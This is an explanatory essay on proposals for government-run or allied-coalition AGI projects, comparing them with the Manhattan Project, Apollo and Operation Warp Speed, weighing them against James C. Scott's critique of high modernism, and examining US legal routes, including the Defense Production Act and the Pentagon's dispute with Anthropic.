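# National and Allied-Coalition AGI Projects as Planned Endgames

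## The plans and the charge of high modernism

National and allied-coalition AGI projects are proposals to put the most powerful artificial intelligence under government direction. In the national version, one government directs the work, whether it owns the laboratories, hires them by contract or merges them into a consortium. In the coalition version, a group of democracies gains a lead in AI over rival states and then offers AI's benefits to countries that accept its terms. Three American texts from mid to late 2024 set off the present debate. They draw on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Atoms for Peace, the American offer in the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology.

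Much of this writing consists of planned endgames, in which the writer names a final arrangement of power over advanced AI and works back to the steps that would produce it. The political scientist James C. Scott gave one of the best-known accounts of how planning on that scale goes wrong. He used the term high modernism for the confident belief that experts, usually acting through the state, can redesign society on scientific lines. A critic could charge the AGI plans with high modernism. Whether the charge holds depends on the specific steps in the plans and on what exactly Scott blamed for the disasters he studied.

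### The basic terms

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Governments do little of this work themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes AI development as mostly private, "with minimal oversight", and then examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of it.

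Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field. Writers disagree on where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) treats AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The definition used by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, is much more demanding. In the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, the definition moves from AGI to superintelligence within one sentence, beginning with systems as good as humans "across all cognitive domains" and ending with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The USCC was still using this definition in its March 2026 working paper, *Two Loops*.

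Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and finds it imprecise. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) writes instead of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can do anything a person can do from a computer and work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. So when one plan has a government "acquiring AGI" and another has democracies leading in "powerful AI", they mean roughly the same thing.

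The planners worry so much about theft because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, has the model without paying for the training. Their worry about timing concerns a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals. In most technologies, a lead of a few months would not be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Project*, thinks superintelligence is different because he expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal about five years of research at the ordinary speed. Much in the plans depends on this expected acceleration, which writers call the intelligence explosion.

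### Three texts from 2024

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had talked for years of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence before Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide public. He did so in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript released on 4 June 2024. In its chapter "The Project", he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the path to the spring of 2020, when Washington ignored the coronavirus for weeks and then appropriated trillions of dollars almost at once. He expects officials to conclude, as AI improves and the first frightening demonstrations arrive, that the technology belongs in the same class as nuclear weapons. The leading labs would then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a core team of a few hundred researchers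 would move to a secure location. He does not expect literal nationalisation, and suggests the labs might relate to the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does today. He argues that the work should not be left in private hands because a startup cannot keep its weights from Chinese spies, no chief executive should command a weapon of this power, and commercial rivals would race each other through the most dangerous period.

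Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim, that the government will step in whether anyone likes it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive." But the chapter also gives a good deal of advice. He calls The Project the only sane option and wants it to start early, since officials would need a couple of years to tighten security and build a working merged lab. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, says he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. The forecast and the advice should be judged separately because different evidence bears on each. Events up to 2028 will settle the forecast but not whether the project is wise, and he says himself that a government could take charge and do the job badly.

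Amodei's essay followed in October 2024. Most of it concerns the good that powerful AI could do in medicine, mental health and poor countries, but the fourth of its five main sections turns to strategy. Amodei sees "no strong reason to believe" AI will inherently favour democracy or peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies must make sure they have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" at how to do this is an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition uses its lead to gain "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, offered to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. This isolates the coalition's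 worst adversaries, until they are better off taking the same bargain and giving up the contest. Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

A footnote credits the name "entente" to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei has since given more space to the dangers. In January 2026 he published a 38-page sequel in which, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he doubts that social and political systems are mature enough to wield such power.

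The USCC gave the idea an official form. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report of 19 November 2024. The first of its ten top recommendations asks Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It would also have Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign funded multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and direct the secretary of defense to give items in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. This is the higher of the two priority ratings that the government can give its orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated or unrated ones, so the AGI programme could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of other buyers.

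The recommendation takes up less than half a page and does not say who would run the programme. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes had also worked through contracts with industry. When the interviewer raised the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks to confront along the way, but said he would rather the United States had the capability than China. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, argues that whichever country secures a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power in its favour. It also judged that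 the United States was ahead at the time in AI models and total computing power, but that China was gaining fast.

### From control to settlement

Together, the three texts describe a sequence of six steps. A government gains control of AGI development. It imposes secrecy so that rivals cannot copy the model weights or the methods behind them. The project builds a lead, then turns it into military superiority. The leading state or coalition then offers other states a share of AI's peaceful benefits in return for restraint or support. If enough states accept, the result is a settlement, a lasting order in which that state or coalition sets the terms for advanced AI.

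| Step | Aschenbrenner | Amodei | USCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Labs merge into a government-led venture | No takeover; companies and democratic governments cooperate closely | Government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies |
| Secrecy | Vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure facilities | Nothing on secrecy inside the labs; the coalition withholds chips from rivals | Not part of the programme; a separate recommendation keeps China-based investors off boards |
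| Lead | Yes, over "the authoritarian powers" | Yes, "even just a temporary one" | Yes; this is the stated goal |
| Superiority | Yes; superintelligence remakes US forces | Yes; "the stick" | Only by implication, in warnings about the balance of power |
| Offer | Peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack | Benefits for countries that back the coalition; "the carrot" | None |
| Settlement | Non-proliferation regime under a US-led umbrella | "Eternal 1991" | None |

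Only the lead appears in full in every column. The other steps depend on it and on each other. Secrecy protects the lead, because a rival who steals the weights catches up overnight. Aschenbrenner considers this almost enough to justify government control, because he doubts that any private company could withstand Chinese intelligence at full effort, whereas a state can vet researchers, watch them and guard the data centres. In June 2024, as summarised in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected the labs to leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. The offer needs the lead because a state with no advantage in AI has nothing scarce to share. It also needs some military power behind it to make countries that would rather compete reconsider.

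The two writers who make an offer attach different conditions to it. Aschenbrenner would include non-democracies from the start. They would give up their superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on applications with military uses. In return, the United States and its allies would promise never to use superintelligence offensively against them. Amodei asks for support for the coalition's "strategy to promote democracy", a political condition that would be harder for an autocratic government to accept. In his plan, the most resistant adversaries join last, when they have few allies left.

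Aschenbrenner and Amodei also differ over the labs. Aschenbrenner's merged venture would be "functionally a project of the national security state", with private civilian products to follow once the danger had passed. Amodei, who runs a frontier lab, proposes an entente that would leave such companies as they are. The USCC proposes only the opening steps of an endgame. Its recommendation ends once the United States has AGI and does not cover what the country should then do with it.

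### Scott's account of how state plans fail

The USCC asks Congress for a government AGI programme in the same chapter where it lists China's handicaps, including "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system." The commissioners evidently did not think this objection applied to a programme run through contracts with American companies. Scott's account can help assess whether it does, and his concern goes well beyond inefficiency.

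Scott (1998), in *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of his book *Seeing Like a State*, traces many of the worst episodes of state development in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries to a combination of three elements:

1. High modernism itself, the aspiration to order nature and society by administrative means.
2. The unrestrained use of the modern state's power to carry out the design.
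3. A civil society too weak to resist. Civil society here means the press, associations, firms, unions, universities and citizens who can organise apart from the state.

Scott blames the combination of the ideology, which supplies the desire, the state, which supplies the means, and a weakened civil society, which supplies "the leveled terrain on which to build". He does not consider utopian hopes dangerous in themselves, but thinks they go wrong when held by rulers with no commitment to democracy or civil rights, and "brutally wrong" when the people subjected to them cannot resist.

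Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, is on Scott's list of leading high modernists, along with Lenin, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara and Jean Monnet, an architect of European integration. Between 1973 and 1976 Nyerere's government moved millions of farmers, many of them by force, from scattered homesteads into planned villages, where officials expected modern farming and public services to make them better off. Planners often chose sites because they were close to a road, with little attention to soil or water. Harvests fell, partly because of drought, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain. The government meant well, but as a one-party state it had the power to move people, and the farmers, who knew which land would bear a crop, had no organised way to refuse.

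Scott attributes high modernists' confidence partly to their claim to speak with the authority of science, which leaves little room for other sources of judgment. If a rational plan is better than whatever custom and accident have produced, then only those who understand the plan are fit to direct it, and political opposition starts to look like ignorance or obstruction. Scott says that the ideology thus tends "to devalue or banish politics". It also looks almost entirely to the future, and the more certain planners are of a better world, the more easily they justify sacrifices to reach it. Scott allows, however, that there may be no alternative to planning when one urgent goal, such as winning a war, overrides all others, and he traces twentieth-century high modernism to Germany's war economy of 1914 to 1918.

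Scott is also fairer to his subjects than his conclusions might suggest. He acknowledges that doctors and engineers who could save lives ran into prejudice and vested interests, and that "we are all beneficiaries" of many nineteenth-century schemes. The pattern is not confined to dictatorships. He observes that where the state does not already dominate society, very large undertakings have called for new public authorities with something like governmental powers, and one of his examples is the effort to send men to the moon.

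Yet liberal democracies have often resisted the full programme, and Scott names three barriers that seem decisive to him. One is the belief in a private sphere where the state has no business interfering. Officials may share this belief, or they may simply fear a political backlash if they ignore it. Another is a private economy. Liberal economists defended markets as a source of wealth and also argued that an economy is far too complex for any hierarchy to manage in detail, which gives governments a practical reason to leave much of it alone.

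Representative institutions are the third barrier and, for Scott, by far the most important. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's explanation of why open societies have avoided famines. Rulers do not go hungry themselves, so they need some other reason to act in time. A free press and free assembly make hunger public, and elections then give officials a selfish motive to relieve it. Planners in a democracy face the same pressure and must adjust large schemes to local opinion or risk losing them at the polls. This works only if people can find out what the government is doing. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that an AGI project should not repeat this, and that the Senate should confirm its key officials.

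## What the plans borrow from the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's footnote is only half right about the vice president. Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945, heard about the uranium research in July 1941 and sat in the five-man group that set policy for it, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. His successor, Harry Truman, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. A few leaders of Congress also knew about the project. The extent of the secrecy matters because Aschenbrenner and the USCC both treat the project as a precedent for what a democracy can do quickly.

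### How the wartime project worked

The US government was slow to start. In October 1939 an adviser read Roosevelt a warning from Albert Einstein that uranium might yield "extremely powerful bombs" and that Germany seemed to be working on the problem. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Universities did most of the early research with money from private foundations.

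The turning point came in July 1941, when Britain's MAUD Committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the new Office of Scientific Research and Development, took the finding to Roosevelt that October. Roosevelt gave his approval without involving Congress, in a handwritten note dated 19 January 1942 that advised Bush to keep the report "in your own safe".

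The Army Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, took command the next month. Roosevelt gave it an initial $500 million that December, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves's organisation built the sites and towns and controlled security, while university teams continued to do much of the science. Columbia and Berkeley worked on ways to separate uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium, and Chicago worked on reactors to make plutonium. Companies turned the laboratory methods into industrial processes. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Kuiken was therefore right that the project worked through contracts, but the government also owned the plants and the uranium,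 set the schedule and was the only customer.

The Manhattan Project cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina (2019) put that at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. The cost looks larger as a share of the economy. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate that the project took 0.4 per cent of national output a year, which would now be $100 billion. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive. Because turnover was high, the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the total at more than 500,000 in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*

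Most of the workers did not know what they were making. Under a practice called compartmentalisation, managers told each worker only what the job required, and Oak Ridge, a town of 75,000 people, did not appear on maps. Bill Wilcox, who worked there, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* that his job interviewer would tell him only that the work was secret. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recounts that scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, lived with their families in government housing while officials monitored their communications. Groves also had a covert counter-intelligence group that worked from the Pentagon but answered to him, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Bush had begun tightening the rules as early as 1940, when he stopped further publication on uranium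 and barred foreign-born scientists from his committee. The bar lasted only until the following year, when he needed Enrico Fermi, an Italian émigré, to head theoretical studies.

The money was harder to hide. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million in a clause that gave no hint of a bomb. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says eight legislators knew what it was for. *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), by a reporter who searched the archives for their accounts, counts seven, including Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House. These leaders told colleagues that the spending was part of the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman, then a senator, investigated until Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop. In 1945 Congressman Engel wanted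 a breakdown of costs and a visit to the Tennessee site. A War Department memorandum from that year, held by the research institute IEER, recommended showing him rough figures for land, housing and roads, which the writer thought would satisfy him for the time being.

Congress funded the Manhattan Project without the scrutiny it usually gives to spending. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the officials in charge of an AGI project, which would be a significant departure from the wartime model.

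### The alliance with Britain

For the inner coalition of democracies, Aschenbrenner suggests something like the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact that Roosevelt and Churchill signed on 19 August 1943. He would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. He expects such allies to provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence.

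The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave the United States and Britain a check on each other's use of the bomb. Neither would ever use it against the other, and neither would use it against anyone else, or pass information to anyone else, without the other's consent. Because the United States was carrying most of the cost, Britain agreed to let the president set the terms for any post-war commercial advantages. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully, but information about large plants would be shared only under ad hoc arrangements approved by the committee.

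The later quarrel followed that division between research and plants. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill promised that "full collaboration" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. Atomic Archive reproduces their note as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube Alloys" was the code name for atomic work. When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the note, and Stimson had to ask the British for one, according to State Department records.

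*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how the partnership then broke down. In November 1945 Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Britain soon announced that it would build reactors to make its own plutonium, and asked for help. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and had earned the information. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that no one had told him it meant plant designs. American officials also worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

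The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, often called the McMahon Act, created a civilian commission to run the programme and barred it from sharing restricted data on weapons and fissile material with any foreign country. Most legislators who voted for it did not know the Quebec Agreement existed. Britain did not publish the agreement until 1954, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record.

Britain still had uranium ore to bargain with. Under an arrangement from July 1946, the two countries split new supplies equally, so ore piled up unused in Britain while the American programme ran short. The shortage brought American officials back to negotiations in late 1947. Under the deal of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got information in nine agreed areas. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, ending Britain's right to be asked before an American atomic attack. Britain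 tested its own bomb in 1952.

This is a discouraging model for a coalition. Britain's check on American use of the bomb lasted less than five years, and a secret promise between two leaders did not bind Congress when it later wrote the law. An ally with something the leading state cannot easily replace would do better, as Britain did with its ore. Japan and South Korea might be in that position with chips.

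### Soviet spies, the Baruch Plan and the end of the monopoly

The secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By the summer of 1945 Stalin knew about the weapon, though most members of Congress did not. American and British officials were still discussing what the president should say if Stalin pressed him about it, according to minutes published by the State Department.

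Truman's administration then tried to use its monopoly to negotiate a settlement. Early in 1946 a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist, proposed that an international authority control all fissile material. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations that June, and Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, and it distrusted inspectors from a United Nations where the United States could count on a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

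The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

In April 1945, Groves predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that if the United States kept its lead, "its future will be much safer" and the chances of world peace much better. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. The American monopoly did not win Soviet consent to international control or deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, thinks the bomb has plausibly made another world war less likely by making direct conflict between nuclear powers potentially suicidal. That may be true, but it is an argument for mutual deterrence, which began only when the monopoly ended.

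Aschenbrenner's models for sharing benefits, Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both came after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949. While it still had the monopoly, it offered the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. A defender of the AGI plans could reply that the United States had few bombs then and was unwilling to threaten Moscow with them, whereas superintelligence would give its owner a much larger advantage. The argument would then depend on the expected intelligence explosion, with no support from the history of the 1940s.

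### Where the comparison breaks down

Martin and Halina pointed out that physicists had worked out the principles of fission before 1942, so most of the Manhattan Project's remaining problems were in engineering, and that after the Trinity test in July 1945 everyone on the project knew the bomb worked. They argued that AI had neither settled principles nor an agreed test for general intelligence, which made a crash programme a much riskier investment.

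Later events have weakened part of that argument. Companies have made great progress without a theory of intelligence, because models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power and data. Chessen and Martell treat these patterns, called scaling laws, as the reason AI now depends on data centres and energy, which money can buy. Martin and Halina also doubted that anyone would concentrate Manhattan-scale sums on AI, but the largest American technology companies now spend several times $30 billion a year on data centres.

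The lack of an agreed endpoint is still a problem. The USCC's definition of AGI extends to superintelligence, so a programme with orders to "acquire" it would have no obvious stopping point. Even a clear goal may not be enough to make a programme stop. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Gosling says an Allied intelligence mission dispelled that fear in 1944, but the work continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

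The materials differ too. Uranium-235 makes up only about one part in 140 of natural uranium, and plutonium has to come from a reactor. Even with a design from Fuchs, the Soviet Union still had to find ore and build an industry. Model weights are a finished product that a thief can copy, so an AGI project would need much better security than Los Alamos had. Chips are still a physical constraint, because whoever steals a model needs a great many of them to run it at scale. In that respect, controls on chip exports resemble the wartime Combined Development Trust, through which the allies bought up uranium ore. Chessen and Martell doubt that such controls will be enough, because China can use larger numbers of older chips and use them more efficiently.

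The economic historian Adam Tooze sees who pays as the important difference between the Manhattan Project and AI. His October 2026 column in the Financial Times, which Al Bayan carried in Arabic, describes the bomb project as a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI came out of the private sector and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Private investors had no stake in the bomb in 1942, although business interests grew up around nuclear weapons later. The column cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, much of it on contractors who worked to keep the money coming. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that took charge of the frontier labs now would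 have to deal with their shareholders and lenders, and ordering a halt could be very expensive.

The Manhattan Project also had a single product with a single use. Chessen and Martell, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the Pentagon, call it "dangerous and misguided" to think of AGI as a wonder weapon that brings a decisive advantage just by existing. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology whose value to a country will depend on how widely its people use it. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which began piecemeal in the private sector and needed regulation before it could work at large scale.

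Aschenbrenner answers this objection by arguing that military and civilian uses can separate later, as when Boeing built bombers for the government and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also concedes in a footnote that the government never lets a private company possess a finished nuclear weapon, so his version of an AGI project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

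In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) says she thinks the nuclear comparison has nonetheless prevailed over all others. She finds it throughout government rhetoric and media coverage, and quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She emphasises that companies release AI models to the public, a difference that Martin and Halina did not list. A nuclear weapon does its damage when someone launches it, but much of the harm from AI may come after a model's release, when people use it to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. A project that concentrated on building the first AGI could miss that danger.

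### What the defenders would keep

Few advocates of a national project claim that AI is physically like a bomb. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* acknowledges that the analogy "is not perfect" and uses it to argue for mastering a dangerous technology instead of pausing it. It proposes that the government pay for models far more powerful than companies can yet afford, so that officials learn what such models can do years before the models reach the market. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the aim as bringing public and private talent together around AI infrastructure.

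Security is the easiest part of the analogy to defend. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. That is a good case for government protection of the labs, but a weaker one for copying Los Alamos, where a government with wide wartime powers failed to keep its most valuable design from Soviet agents. The finding also doesn't settle whether the state has to direct the research to guard it.

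Defenders also draw a lesson about command. Aschenbrenner calls his reasoning Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of long-established institutions. He argues that courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government's use of its weapons, while the special governance arrangements at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested." *America's Superintelligence Project* proposes safeguards "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked.

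But as Gibbons explains, the American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with this. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. Gibbons sees a similar danger in AI company heads who decide alone what to release. Moving that decision to the White House would be an improvement because an elected official would make it, but under the nuclear model that official would still decide alone.

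### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

Chessen and Martell accept that the United States may want a very large AGI programme, but they would model it on the Apollo moon programme. They estimate that Apollo took about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project, but civilians led it and the public could follow it. They think secrecy would damage trust in AI, much as the association with nuclear weapons damaged nuclear power. They say the nuclear power industry has caused only 11 American deaths in 70 years.

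Their programme would pay for safety research, energy, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also help small firms adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices brought new methods to farmers. It would pursue diplomacy with China to avoid a militarised race. Success would then depend much more on how well American society used AI than on reaching AGI first.

The Apollo comparison has its own weaknesses. The moon landing was also a contest with a rival, and it had a goal as definite as the bomb's. Chessen and Martell want to protect expensive models from theft, so some of the work would have to stay secret. Spreading the technology widely also does little to prevent the misuse that worries Gibbons.

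Another proposal takes its name from Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Laye, in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), notes that the government planned and scheduled the work of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes in detail. He thinks this is no longer realistic because most leading researchers work for a few private labs. He draws on a workshop where six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts considered the government's possible role. By his account, they were very sceptical that it could manage development directly.

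Under Warp Speed, the government paid for manufacturing and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, while the companies kept their products and the drug regulator judged the results. In Laye's version for AI, the government would define the target and the tests, coordinate computing power, fund some high-risk research and protect the labs from foreign spies. His target is a system that could compress ten years of AI research into one, and he is "certain" that the right coordination would produce it within a year. He gives little reason for this confidence. Vaccine developers could use clinical trials to check whether they had succeeded, whereas Laye himself says that AI still lacks agreed definitions and benchmarks.

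Of the three templates, Warp Speed would disrupt the current industry least. It would also leave company chief executives in command of the most powerful models, the arrangement Aschenbrenner most wants to end.

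## How a government would take control of AGI development

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that "defense contracting or similar" could join the cloud companies, the labs and the government in one venture, but he leaves the details as "a story for another day." How much control a government would gain depends on those details. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" "can obscure as much as it clarifies". A state can own a large part of a lab without having any say over what it trains, or block a release without owning any of the lab. American law offers routes ranging from ordinary purchases to outright ownership, and the more forceful ones generally require more from Congress.

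### Contracts and blacklists

The US government can buy frontier AI if Congress appropriates the money and a company is willing to sell, and it can write conditions into the contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users. Neither arrangement gave officials a say in how Anthropic trained its next model.

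That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction in its usage policy and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

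On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for vendors that might compromise government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

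A blacklist of this kind gives a government far more leverage than the contract does. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion, so the company could have done without the $200 million contract. But its cloud providers are also defence contractors, and a ban on all dealings with them might have left it unable to train models.

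The courts have split over these measures. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had penalised it without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She said the Pentagon remains free to choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, but Lin's ruling remained in effect. The majority found enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

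Earlier in the appeals case, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A government that acted against a lab in an emergency could hope for similar deference, although taking over a company is a much greater intrusion than refusing to buy from it.

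The blacklist cut off a supplier whose product Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon still did not get an unrestricted Claude.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that its Title I contains powers of very different strength. One is the power to set priorities, which the government routinely uses to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The DX rating that the USCC wants for the AI industry works this way. A priority order would give the Pentagon earlier access to the same Claude that everyone else gets.

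Under Title I, the president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. The government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the powers remain largely untested in court.

Whether the Defense Production Act's powers would work on an AI lab depends on what the government demands. If it demanded Claude without the contractual bans on certain uses, its lawyers could argue that the model would be the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that it does not offer anyone an unrestricted Claude, and that a federal regulation normally lets companies reject orders for things they do not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the Act's allocation clause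 arguably favours the government.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would have a weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts have also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court recently used that reasoning, known as the major questions doctrine, to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. Anthropic could also argue that its training decisions are expression, so forced retraining would breach the First Amendment. When the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one federal magistrate refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. But the FBI relied on a weaker law than the DPA, which expressly grants powers of compulsion.

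A national AGI project would require more than either of these demands, because the government would have to tell a lab what to train next, who could work on it and where to keep the weights. The closest support in the DPA for such orders is its definition of services, which covers the development of critical technology. The allocation power looks better suited to chips and data centres, which resemble the metals it was once used to ration. A president might be able to use the DPA to gather computing power for a project but have trouble using it to direct the research.

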